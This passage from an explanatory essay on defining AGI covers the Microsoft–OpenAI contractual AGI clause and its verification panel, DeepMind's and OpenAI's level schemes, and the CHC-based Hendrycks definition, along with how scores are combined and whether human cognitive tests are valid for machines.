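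The panel therefore made it harder for the side with the stronger motive to declare AGI early. Nolan counts the panel as a win for Microsoft and quotes the analyst Zeus Kerravala, who thought Microsoft had traded its exclusive role as OpenAI's computing supplier for "technological certainty and long-term IP access". According to The Decoder, Microsoft also won the right to pursue AGI by itself, which the earlier terms had ruled out until 2030.

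The announcement gave neither Microsoft nor the panel a way to start the process. If OpenAI had built AGI without declaring it, the panel would have had nothing to verify. OpenAI would have had to keep paying Microsoft, but it might have preferred that to attention from regulators. The companies also described the trigger in three ways: AGI being verified, AGI being declared, and simply "AGI". If the panel had taken six months to reach a verdict, the revenue payments would have continued throughout, but lawyers could have argued about whether exclusivity had already ended.

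The panel was a better way to settle a claim than the board, since its members were supposed to be independent of both companies. The public would have received a yes or a no. The announcement does not name any members or explain who would appoint them, how many votes they would need or what criteria they would apply, and neither company appears to have published any of this since. TechRadar's *Microsoft says ‘once AGI is declared by OpenAI’ it will be verified* raised most of these questions that week. It also described AGI as now a formal, technical milestone, for a system that could think across domains and learn independently, but those criteria are not in the companies' announcement. Siegler wondered how a panel could define AGI when the companies could not.

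A secret standard can work well enough between two companies that have both read it, but outsiders would have had trouble interpreting a "no" from the panel. It could have meant that the system was bad at half of all jobs, or that it was good at them but unlikely to make $100 billion.

### "Unchanged" from what?

On 27 February 2026, OpenAI announced new funding and new partners, most importantly Amazon, Microsoft's main rival in cloud computing. Amazon planned to invest $50 billion, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that analyses Microsoft's business. The same day, OpenAI and Microsoft issued a joint statement to reassure people that their own deal stood. They wrote that "AGI definition and processes are unchanged" (OpenAI, 2026) but did not give the definition.

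This confirmed that a contractual definition existed and that the companies agreed they had kept it. It is weak evidence that the definition had not changed, because outsiders could not compare it with an earlier one. The phrase could have referred to the charter's wording from the 2019 contract, to that wording with the profit test added in 2023, or to something the parties wrote in October 2025. The trial exhibit that came out in May shows what the definition was in 2019, but not whether the profit test was still in force.

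The profit test may not have survived in its reported form. It referred to the maximum profits that early investors could receive, but the October restructuring removed the cap on Microsoft's returns, and OpenAI's investors now hold ordinary shares, which have no maximum return. The companies could have kept $100 billion as a fixed sum, or they could have dropped the test in October, in which case "unchanged" was true only of the previous four months. Either way, the same rights still depended on AGI, and each side had the same reasons for wanting an early or late verdict.

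### Payments without a trigger

Two months later the companies amended the agreement again. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", according to the terms OpenAI (2026) published on 27 April. Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but no longer exclusively, and OpenAI can sell through any cloud provider. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) reports that, in exchange for giving up exclusivity, Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of what it earns from reselling OpenAI's products.

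OpenAI can no longer reduce these payments by declaring AGI early, nor would a late verdict bring Microsoft more. The payments end on a set date or when they reach a set total. The companies have not disclosed the total, but both presumably know it and can check their accounts against it. They therefore have little reason left for the dispute that the panel was meant to prevent.

The announcement does not contain the word "AGI", so the claim that the clause no longer applies is an inference, though a widely shared one. Willison drew it from the phrase about technology progress and qualified it with "as far as I can tell". He noted that The Verge had reached the same conclusion, and Directions on Microsoft reads the phrase the same way.

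They are almost certainly right about the money, and the fixed licence and the end of exclusivity remove two more of the old triggers. It is less clear whether they are right about Microsoft's access to confidential research methods. Under the October agreement, that access was to last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030. The April announcement mentions neither this access nor the limits on Microsoft's computing power. Because the companies described the new deal as an amendment, terms they didn't mention may still be in force. If so, the panel could still have a small role, and an early verdict would still favour OpenAI by ending Microsoft's access to research methods sooner. Brockman has said that no contract now depends on the term "AGI", which would rule this out if he meant it literally.

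The April terms don't make it any clearer whether OpenAI has built AGI or ever will. In almost seven years, the companies never announced a declaration of AGI or a verdict from the panel, so nobody outside them has seen any version of the definition applied to a model.

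## Definitions by level: Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) replaced a single threshold for AGI with a series of levels, and placed named chatbots from that year on the lowest. OpenAI created its own scale eight months later. Both scales have five levels, but a system could move up one without moving up the other.

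### Six principles and a grid

The DeepMind team began with nine existing definitions and drew six principles from their strengths and weaknesses. A definition should, like Gubrud's, concern what a system can do, not how it does it. It should measure both generality (how many kinds of task a system can handle) and performance (how well it handles them). The tasks should be cognitive rather than physical, and some should be "metacognitive", such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. A robot body would make a system more general, but a system could be AGI without one. A system's abilities should count even if nobody deploys the system. Tests should reflect things that people value in real life, which the team calls ecological validity. A definition should also mark stages on the way to AGI instead of a single endpoint.

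Generality and performance form the two sides of a grid. A system is either narrow or general, and it performs at one of five levels. (Level 0 is for software without AI.)

| Level | Performance required | Narrow examples | General examples in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Language models writing short essays | None |
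| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4. Exceptional (at first "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None |

"Skilled adults" are people who have the skill in question, so testers would compare a system's written English with that of fluent, literate adults. An Expert translation system has to be better than about nine in ten translators, which is much harder than being better than nine in ten people. "Skilled adults" is a clearer comparison group than the charter's "humans", though someone still has to decide who counts as a translator.

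"Levels of AGI" rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures were better than most people could draw, although the paper's own definition of Expert requires a comparison with people who can draw. The paper also suggested that DALL-E 2 might be only Competent in practice, because most users struggled to write prompts that produced its best results.

The last column of the table is out of date, since it gives the team's estimate of where ChatGPT and Google's Bard stood in 2023. The team placed the best language models of that time at two levels, Emerging AGI overall and Competent narrow AI at a few tasks such as short essays and simple coding. A September 2025 revision of the paper still marked every general level above Emerging as "not yet achieved", but it also kept the 2023 examples, so it provides little evidence about the models of 2025.

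The names of the levels can mislead. Because one level is called "Emerging AGI", someone could cite the grid to argue that AGI arrived with ChatGPT. But Competent is the level that fits most earlier ideas of AGI, as Aguilera Briones (2026) notes in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, so someone else could cite the same grid to argue that AGI did not arrive with ChatGPT.

Autonomy has a separate scale, which describes how people work with a system. At the lowest level, a human does everything without AI. At the higher levels, in order, the AI is a tool that automates small parts of a task, a consultant that does substantial work when asked, a collaborator on equal terms, an expert that leads while a human gives guidance, and an agent that works alone. Better systems make the higher levels possible, but people can still choose lower ones. For example, even when cars can drive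 themselves anywhere, driving schools may want some that can't. A system that outperforms everyone but acts only on request would therefore be at the top of DeepMind's grid, but it would arguably not be AGI under OpenAI's charter, which requires systems to be "highly autonomous".

### What the grid leaves open

A general system must perform well on a "wide range of non-physical tasks", but the team did not list the tasks. It named areas that a test should cover, including language, mathematics, spatial reasoning, social intelligence, creativity and learning. It thought that choosing the tasks would take people from many institutions and disciplines, so it published no test and used its own judgement to place ChatGPT.

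The team also did not settle how many of the tasks a system must pass at a given level. The paper refers in different places to "most tasks", "the majority" and "a very high percentage" that is probably below 100%. The team considered a fixed share, such as 90%, but left the right figure as an open research question.

The paper's criteria for whether a system has reached a level can conflict. Passing the majority of the tasks is enough to show that it has, but finding tasks that people can typically do and the system can't is enough to show that it hasn't. A system that passes 70% of tasks at the Competent level could therefore meet both conditions.

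No list could contain everything a general intelligence can do, so the team wanted a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks. This is sensible, but a system might qualify as Competent AGI in March and no longer qualify in June without having changed. Anyone who bets on a level would need to specify which version of the test counts.

The team also left open whether the humans in the comparison may use tools, and suggested that the answer might differ by task. For a self-driving car, the useful comparison is with a driver who has modern safety aids, because that is who would otherwise be driving.

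Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, offer a scale with five levels of generality. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they object that the grid treats generality as all or nothing. The objection seems right, because a system that was excellent at law, medicine and accounting but useless at everything else would be hard to call either narrow or general.

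### One system, three possible levels

Suppose testers have agreed on 100 tasks, and nobody disputes that a system performs at the Expert level on 60 of them and at the Emerging level on the other 40. The system's general level still depends on how the testers combine the scores.

| Rule | Calculation | General level |
|---|---|---|
| Highest level reached on more than half of the tasks | Expert on 60% | Expert AGI |
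| Average of the level numbers, rounded | 60% × 3 + 40% × 1 = 2.2 | Competent AGI |
| Highest level reached on at least 90% of the tasks | Competent or better on 60%, Emerging or better on 100% | Emerging AGI |
| Level of the weakest task | Emerging | Emerging AGI |

The average puts the system at a level it doesn't have on any single task. Under the majority rule, if the developer improved the system until it beat every human at its 60 good tasks, but left the other 40 unchanged, the system would count as artificial superintelligence while still doing those 40 like an unskilled person. The weakest-task rule is too strict, since one odd failure among thousands of tasks would keep a system at a low level. The 2023 team pointed out that people's abilities are uneven too, and we still call people generally intelligent.

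The result also depends on how finely the testers divide the tasks. Suppose 30 of the system's 60 Expert tasks are kinds of programming, and a second group of testers merges them into 5. The system is now Expert on 35 tasks out of 75, or about 47%. Under the majority rule, the same system falls from Expert AGI to Emerging AGI.

DeepMind researchers have since favoured the strict end of the table. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Dan Altman and colleagues (2026) treat a system's AGI level as the "floor" of its general capability, with its strengths as spikes above that floor. By that reading, the system with 60 Expert tasks is Emerging AGI. They attribute the floor to the original Levels scheme, but the same system would have been Expert under the looser phrases in the 2023 paper. This is a small case of definitional drift, since the lead author and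 level names are the same but the rule is stricter. The 2026 paper carries a note that it represents only its authors' opinion, so the stricter rule isn't company policy.

*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) sets out an even stricter rule. A system reaches a level only if it meets the threshold in every family of tests, such as reasoning, memory or tool use, and its score in each family is its worst result there. This rule leaves much less to argue about once the tests exist, but it lets one bad test decide the level.

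Morris and colleagues also show that a real model's average result can be far above its lowest, or floor. They measure each result in standard deviations above or below the human average, capped at three in either direction so that one superhuman skill can't dominate the model's average. On the AIME 2025 mathematics contest, humans averaged 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2, which is 1.99 standard deviations higher. Its average across the tests is about 0.49 standard deviations above the human mean. Its floor is 1.02 below the mean, on the ARC-AGI-1 visual puzzles, where roughly five people in six would score higher.

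The researchers call the standard deviation of these capped results the jaggedness index, which is 1.50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 2.29 and 0.47 on the two tests, for an index of 0.91. Both results are above the human average, so the two rules at least agree that the model is above average. Two tests are far too few for a general rating, and the human groups differed because the mathematics baseline consisted of experts. The researchers offered the numbers to illustrate the method and did not assign either model a level.

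### DeepMind's later definitions

In April 2025, DeepMind used the levels to define the kind of system its safety research was preparing for. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) chose level 4, which requires performance at or above the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They renamed it from "Virtuoso" to "Exceptional" because they thought the new word described it better, and the Levels paper later adopted the new name. Both versions state the same percentile, so readers can check that only the name changed, which would be harder with a phrase like "generally smarter than humans".

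The safety paper uses level 4 as an illustration, not as its definition of AGI, because different dangers come from different abilities. It also says developers could plausibly build "powerful AI systems" by 2030. Shortening this to "DeepMind expects AGI by 2030" turns a possibility into a forecast and obscures whether AGI means matching the median professional or outperforming 99 in 100.

Shane Legg, an author of both papers, has used another scale in public. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he told an interviewer that there was a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028, meaning an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. He expected "full AGI" three to six years after that, and said it would cover everything human minds can do, including creating new scientific theories and symphonies. Minimal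 AGI is probably easier to reach than Competent AGI, because most people are not skilled at most things. For example, a median accountant knows far more about accounting than a typical person does.

The biggest change came in March 2026 with *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which calls the Levels paper a "first step" and tries to add the account of what to test that it lacked. The paper divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. The list draws on psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science as a whole, while the definition built on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory starts from that single theory of human abilities.

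Testers would give a system many tasks for each of the ten faculties, using questions that developers have not seen and that an independent third party has audited. They would give the same tasks, under the same conditions and with the same tools, to a large, representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. They would then plot where the system falls among these people on each faculty.

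Burnell and colleagues do not attach the old level names to the results. A system below the median on even one of the ten faculties has a significant weakness, and they say clearly that it doesn't match the generality of human intelligence. A system above the median on all ten matches at least half of the people sampled on each faculty. One at the 99th percentile on all ten matches almost anyone in the sample, but they would still want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions. The framework can therefore show fairly firmly that a system lacks the generality of human intelligence, but it doesn't specify a result that would show a system has it.

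A strong faculty can't make up for a weak one here, which solves part of the problem in the 60–40 example. The same problem remains within each faculty, because results from many reasoning tasks have to be combined into one reasoning score, and Burnell and colleagues don't specify how. With a simple average, a system that was very good at deduction but very bad at analogies might still pass. "Generation" also includes controlling a body or a robot, which the 2023 scheme would have excluded as physical. Whether a chatbot could reach the human median on that faculty may depend on how much weight the testers give to movement.

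The old and new percentiles are hard to compare because the same performance can sound much more impressive against the new comparison group. Suppose 2 in every 100 adults with a secondary education can program, and a system is exactly as good as the median programmer. In the 2023 scheme it is Competent at programming. In the 2026 sample it beats the 98 adults who can't program and one of the two who can, which puts it at the 99th percentile. These figures are invented, and programming is only a small part of the ten faculties.

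The April 2025 paper kept the first scheme except for one word, and the jaggedness paper tightened that scheme's rule for combining scores. The cognitive framework still measures both breadth and depth, but it changes the tasks, the humans used for comparison and the way of combining results. It is closer to a replacement for the first scheme, although DeepMind has presented it as the next step.

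The framework is also unfinished. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the available tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and the profiles they published describe three hypothetical systems. In a Google blog post, *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced the framework and launched a public competition to build the missing tests. Neither of DeepMind's 2026 papers places a current model on the 2023 levels.

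### OpenAI's five kinds of use

OpenAI showed its own scale to employees at a company meeting in July 2024. The wording, which Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) took from an OpenAI document that Bloomberg had reproduced, is brief:

| Level | OpenAI's description |
|---|---|
| 1. Chatbots | AI with conversational language |
| 2. Reasoners | Human-level problem-solving |
| 3. Agents | Systems that can take actions |
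| 4. Innovators | AI that can aid in invention |
| 5. Organizations | AI that can do the work of an organization |

Executives told staff that OpenAI was on level 1 and close to level 2, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI scale ranks progress toward ‘human-level’ problem solving*. They and other senior leaders had written the levels and might adjust them after hearing from employees, investors and the board.

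DeepMind's levels rank how well a system performs, while OpenAI's rank what people could use it for. Only level 2 of OpenAI's scale compares the system with a person, one with a doctorate-level education and no tools, and the comparison covers only "basic" problems. Bloomberg reports that an agent should be able to spend several days acting for a user, but the scale doesn't require it to do the job well, so an agent that made serious mistakes might qualify. Level 5 refers to the work of an "organization" without specifying its size or type.

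A system can meet OpenAI's levels out of order. AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, surely aids in invention but can't hold a conversation, so it would meet level 4 without meeting level 1. On DeepMind's grid, it is Superhuman and narrow. OpenAI places agents below innovators, whereas the 2023 DeepMind team expected fully autonomous agents to become practical only with Exceptional AGI or superintelligence. Part of the difference is that DeepMind's "agent" needs no continuous supervision, which is a stronger requirement than OpenAI's several days of work.

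OpenAI did not label any of its levels AGI. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, asked whether AGI was level 5, level 4 or an unlisted level 6. Axios called them five levels *of* AGI, which would make the ChatGPT of 2024 a first-level AGI, while Bloomberg treated them as steps *towards* it. Altman's later remark that some people would call each level AGI did not settle the matter. Goldman suspected that the omission was useful to OpenAI, whose board could still cut off Microsoft's rights by declaring AGI. Her suspicion is reasonable but unproven, though OpenAI could have announced progress through all five levels without ever saying whether it had reached AGI.

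### Many boundaries in place of one

Defining AGI by levels replaces one disputed arrival date with several. Two people who disagree about whether AGI exists might still agree that a system is above Competent but below Exceptional, which may be all a government needs to know. The 2023 DeepMind team also expected the risks to differ by level, with widespread job losses becoming a danger around Expert AGI and most of the extreme risks emerging at Exceptional AGI and superintelligence. A government that waited for a single announcement of "AGI" might start preparing for unemployment too late.

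Critics can reply that each new boundary raises the old dispute again. DeepMind's 2023 levels mostly settle which humans to compare a system with, but not which tasks or test conditions to use, so the same dispute can recur at each of the five levels. Other people can also use the levels' names for other things. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, from the research and advisory firm Forrester, uses "competent AGI" for a system that works within one domain under close supervision. That system would probably count as narrow on DeepMind's grid.

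The choice of rule for combining scores matters more when a system's performance is uneven. If a system performs at much the same level on every task, the different rules give nearly the same rating, and a dispute about the exact boundary between levels changes that rating by one level at most. The 60–40 system could be rated anywhere from Emerging to Expert depending on the rule, a range from the chatbots of 2023 to a machine that outperforms nine in ten professionals.

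## A definition built on human cognitive testing

DeepMind's 2023 levels came without a list of tasks a general system should do well. In October 2025, 33 authors took such a list from psychology. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of "a well-educated adult". It tests ten abilities, adds the results into a score between 0% and 100%, and counts only 100% as AGI. The lead author, Dan Hendrycks, runs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. His co-authors include people who disagree about much else in AI, such as Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI; Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of language models; and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google.

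### How psychologists sort abilities

The list comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. The theory groups abilities by how people's test scores vary together. Suppose 1,000 people take tests of vocabulary, general knowledge, number series and matrix puzzles, in which they pick the missing piece of a pattern. People who do well on one test tend to do well on the others. Psychologists call this the positive manifold. But vocabulary scores correlate more strongly with general-knowledge scores than with puzzle scores. Factor analysis is the statistical method that finds such clusters and estimates how much of the variation each one accounts for.

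*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) summarises the three-level hierarchy of abilities that more than a century of human cognitive testing has produced. Dozens of narrow abilities, such as repeating a string of digits, are at the bottom. These group into broad abilities, such as working memory, and the general factor, g, is at the top.

In the example, the puzzles and number series would belong to fluid intelligence, which is reasoning about unfamiliar problems. The other two tests would belong to crystallized intelligence, which is what people have learned. The two correlate, but Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026) explain in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* that fluid reasoning generally peaks and declines earlier than knowledge does. This difference is one reason to measure them separately.

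Almost all the major intelligence tests that psychologists give one person at a time now follow CHC designs, at least implicitly. Kevin McGrew, who helped develop the theory, is one of the paper's 33 authors. The theory has critics within psychology, and the paper refers readers to them. Even so, the theory gave AI researchers a definition of general intelligence that they had lacked, drawn from existing research on human testing. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) finds it surprising that they had argued about general intelligence largely without using that research.

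The clusters describe how scores vary among people. Another population, such as language models, might produce different clusters or none.

### Ten abilities at ten points each

Hendrycks and colleagues reworked CHC's broad abilities into ten, each worth 10% of the total score. They measure each ability with smaller tests, mostly worth one to four percentage points each.

| Ability | Sample task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
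|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a product manual | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Count someone's pens after she buys several bags of them | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip to three cities around the available flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put three nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
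| Long-term memory storage | Repeat a limerick after two days' worth of other experiences | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses for a pencil as possible in a minute | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Recognise a shape after someone has rotated it | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Decide whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Name the colour of an image as quickly as possible | 3 | 3 |
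| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

The first version of the paper gave GPT-5 a total of 58%, so some later articles use that figure. A third of GPT-5's gain over GPT-4 came from vision and hearing, where GPT-4 scored zero because it could not process images or sound.

"Storage" here means learning something new and keeping it, while "retrieval" means finding what one already knows without making things up. Both models earned their four retrieval points for fluency and none for avoiding invented facts. To earn points for the latter, a model needed an error rate below 5% on a set of factual questions. There was no partial credit, so a model that cut its rate from 40% to 6% would gain nothing. A zero in the table therefore means a model passed none of the tests for an ability, though it may still have some of the ability.

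These results are for older models. In August 2026 the project's website, also by Hendrycks and colleagues, still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and there seems to be no official score for a 2026 model. Some of GPT-5's gaps have probably narrowed since. GPT-5 lost two points on induction (working out a hidden rule) and one on adaptation (noticing when the rule changes), and the paper relates both to the ARC-AGI puzzles. On the second set of these puzzles, ARC-AGI-2, GPT-5 scored between 10% and 18%, depending on the version of the model. By April 2026 GPT-5.5 had reached 85%, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026), and Astra has since done very well on the third set. But good results on these puzzles don't establish how a model would score on the paper's own tests, and induction and adaptation account for only 3 of the 43 points that GPT-5 was missing.

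### Turning ten scores into one

Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, took the GPT-5 score to suggest that "we're already halfway to AGI" and expected ordinary research and engineering to close most of the remaining gap. Khoja also co-wrote the definition. But the 57% score can only measure how much of the progress to AGI has been made if every point represents the same amount of progress. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, calls this commensurability and points out that putting scores on a common scale doesn't create it. The definition gives one point for judging simple patterns in music and one for writing a well-structured essay. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to emphasise breadth, and they accept that other weights could be reasonable.

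Adding the scores also lets a high score in one ability make up for a low score in another. GPT-5's full marks in mathematics raise its total by exactly as much as its lack of long-term memory storage lowers it. The paper warns that a system could score 90% with nothing for memory storage and have a kind of amnesia, so it recommends publishing all ten scores along with the total.

Fourati's answer is to use averages that punish imbalance. The generalized mean of ten scores, s₁ to s₁₀, is

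M(p) = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10]^(1/p)

When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary (arithmetic) mean. As p falls, low scores count for more. As p approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the ten scores' product. When p is −1, the result is the harmonic mean, and as p falls toward negative infinity, the result approaches the lowest of the ten scores. For a system with two abilities, scored at 90 and 10, the arithmetic mean is 50, the geometric mean is 30 and the harmonic mean is 18.

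Nobody knows how much compensation general intelligence allows, so Fourati doesn't pick one value of p. He plots the mean for every value from −1 to 1 and takes the average height of the curve, which he calls the area under it. GPT-5 scores 24% on this measure and GPT-4 scores 7%. The next table compares his results for GPT-5, which use the first version's total of 58%, with a recalculation from the current scores (90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30). The recalculation leaves the zero unchanged.

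| Way of combining GPT-5's scores | Fourati's figure | Current scores, true zero |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (p = 1) | 58% | 57% |
| p = 0.5 | 50% | 49% |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 16% | 0% |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0% | 0% |
| Average from p = −1 to p = 1 | 24% | 22% |

A geometric mean multiplies scores together, and GPT-5 has a score of zero, so its geometric mean has to be 0%. Fourati gets 16% because he replaces any score below 0.000001 with 0.000001 to keep the formula from breaking down. His paper puts scores on a scale from 0 to 100, where this replacement gives about 10%. It gives 16% only if the scores run from 0 to 1, which makes the minimum a hundred times larger relative to the other scores. (With the current scores, the 0-to-1 scale gives 15%.) A minimum of one percentage point would have given 39%. The published 16% therefore depends on the choice of minimum at least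 as much as on GPT-5's scores, and Fourati's own text describes the geometric mean as near zero for both models.

His area measure is much less sensitive to this choice, since a true zero lowers it only from 24% to about 22%. It depends more on the range of p. With a true zero, the mean is zero for every p from −1 to 0, which is half the range, so a model with perfect scores in nine abilities and zero in the tenth would get only about 36%.

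That weakens Fourati's evidence for his measure. He notes that GPT-5's 24% is close to its results on ARC-AGI-2, and that GPT-4's 7% is close to its roughly 6% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, another reasoning test. But solving an ARC puzzle doesn't require storing long-term memories. If GPT-5.5 would still score zero for memory storage, its score on the area measure could be no more than about 36%, compared with 85% on ARC-AGI-2, so the agreement in 2025 was probably a coincidence.

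Fourati also simulates a model identical to GPT-5 except that it scores 30 for memory storage instead of 0. With the current scores, its arithmetic mean would be 60%, its geometric mean 54% and its harmonic mean 49%, so the choice of average matters far less without the zero.

The choice of average affects how close a system appears to be to AGI, but not whether it counts as AGI under the definition. Each ability is capped at ten points, so a system can reach 100% only with full marks in all ten, and every one of these averages then gives 100%.

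If people accept a threshold below 100%, strengths can again compensate for weaknesses. A system could score 95% with half of the memory-storage points missing. Khoja and Hiscott gave a 50% chance of a score of at least 95% by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030, and Khoja later wrote that newer models had made him more confident in this forecast. Even a score of 100% allows some compensation within abilities. Social science covers five subjects, including psychology and geography, but a system gets full marks for being proficient in any two.

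### Grading a model

Some parts of this ten-score definition are easy to settle. A model gets full marks for deduction if it scores at least 86% on a named set of logic problems and hasn't simply memorised them. For adaptation, it must make fewer than 15 errors on a card-sorting test that psychologists give to people. Two graders who ran these tests would usually agree.

Other parts depend on judgement. One task is to decide which part of a piece of music is out of place, and another is to hold a conversation without long delays or too many interruptions. The paper presents its definition as a collection of task descriptions, not a dataset or an automatic evaluation. Anyone may grade a system by hand, using the best tests available at the time. Different people may give different scores, and readers can decide whose judgement seems reasonable.

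This openness makes it harder for developers to prepare a model, whereas they can train one on a fixed test until the score means little. But it also leaves nobody to certify a result. If one careful grader gives a model 100% and another gives it 97%, the model is AGI by the first score but not the second, and the paper gives no way to resolve the disagreement. A prediction market, *By which years will AGI be released (Hendrycks definition >95%)?*, also relies on someone's judgment, since it concerns systems with a score "eventually judged to be above 95%". A score of exactly 95% would satisfy Khoja's forecast but not the market.

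Outsiders cannot repeat the official induction test, worth four points, because it uses two private sets of matrix puzzles that belong to the authors. Keeping the puzzles private prevents models from training on them. Aguilera Briones rates the definition highly for testability and for naming its comparison group, but still considers the adaptation of the tests, the weights and the certification to be matters of discretion.

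The rules on tools could change a score even more than the choice of grader. To test memory storage, testers must start a new session and switch off external tools such as internet search. But many AI products now keep notes about their users between sessions, and the paper doesn't say whether a notes file that the system writes for itself counts as an external tool. It generally criticizes such aids as "capability contortions", in which a strength makes up for a weakness, and suggests that real long-term memory might be a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights, the numbers set during training.

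Suppose testers allowed the notes file, and GPT-5 used it to pass the storage tasks that mostly need only text, such as recalling a phone number or following a user's style preferences. Those tasks are worth six points, so GPT-5's total would rise from 57% to 63%. Its geometric mean would rise from 0% to 58%, even though the underlying model would be the same.

There is a good case for the ban, because a psychologist testing someone's memory takes away their notebook. But the ban is hard to apply consistently to a machine, which has no obvious boundary, like a person's skull, between inside and outside. The paper allows internet search for questions about current affairs. Its tests of GPT-5 also used a mode that can switch to long written reasoning, which is arguably another way of using a strength (writing) to cover for a weakness.

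### What a person would score

A score of 100% is supposed to represent a well-educated adult, but most well-educated adults would probably fall short of it. Full marks for induction require scoring in the top tenth of a human population. The standard for each of the ten speed tests is the average well-educated adult, so roughly half of such adults would miss it. Mathematics includes competition-level algebra and multivariable calculus.

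A hypothetical lawyer who reads widely and argues well would lose two points because she never studied calculus and three because she knows only basic algebra, geometry and probability. She solves matrix puzzles better than 70% of people, but that earns only half marks for induction, so she loses two more. She loses another point because she can't produce a short video of a grizzly bear catching a fish, one of the sample tasks for visual processing. With full marks for everything else, she would score 92%. A well-educated deaf adult would lose most of the points for auditory processing, though nobody would doubt that this person has general intelligence.

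Hendrycks and colleagues partly anticipate this by explaining that 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything on the list, not just someone with a degree. That standard is legitimate but stricter than the definition's opening sentence. A model could match the typical well-educated adult in every ability and still not count as AGI by its score.

The paper's tables give scores for two models and no people. Testing several hundred graduates under the same rules would show what a typical score is and how much each person's scores vary across abilities. DeepMind's 2026 framework proposes something similar with a broader sample of adults. If the median graduate scored 80%, for example, a score of 57% would be closer to typical human performance than it now appears.

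### Whether the tests mean the same thing for machines

Psychologists call a test valid if good evidence supports the conclusions people draw from its scores. Matrix puzzles are useful because people who solve them well usually do well on other cognitive tests, so twenty minutes of puzzles reveals a fair amount about a stranger's cognitive abilities. But a language model might solve them because it was trained on thousands of similar puzzles, in which case the result reveals little about its other abilities.

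The speed tests have the same problem. Slow processing can hold back reasoning and learning in people, but a language model's speed depends partly on the computers that run it. A company could therefore raise its model's score by buying faster chips.

In people, scores on reasoning puzzles predict many other abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that this may not hold for AI, which is one reason they give reasoning the same weight as every other ability.

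Reynolds makes the objection more precise by separating four uses of CHC theory in AI testing. Researchers can use it as a checklist to keep a test from covering only one kind of task. They can use it to describe how AI systems' scores vary together. They can also treat the scores as measurements of underlying abilities, or use them to predict performance elsewhere and make decisions. Each use needs its own evidence, and success in one doesn't establish the next.

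The evidence that AI scores behave like human ones is mixed. Reynolds cites a 2024 study by Ilić and Gignac of 591 language models on 12 tests. As with people, models that did well on one test tended to do well on the others, and the researchers found a strong general factor. But the four narrower factors beneath it had no clear interpretation, so the result supports something like g in machines but not the rest of the CHC hierarchy.

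The pattern may not be stable either. In a 2026 analysis of four benchmarks by Krakauer, which Reynolds also describes, a single dimension accounted for 92% of the variation among models from 2023 and 2024, but only 64% once models that reason at length before answering had arrived. Krakauer calls the analysis preliminary, and four benchmarks are too few to establish a second factor. Still, the result suggests that the structure of AI abilities might change within two years, unlike that of human abilities.

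In another study that Reynolds cites, Jung and colleagues ranked language models by their scores on psychological tests designed for people, and then by how the models behaved on corresponding tasks. The rankings didn't agree, and for sexism and racism they ran in opposite directions. The result is a reason for caution about using human tests on models in general, but it is weaker evidence about tests of memory or arithmetic, in which the model has to perform the task itself.

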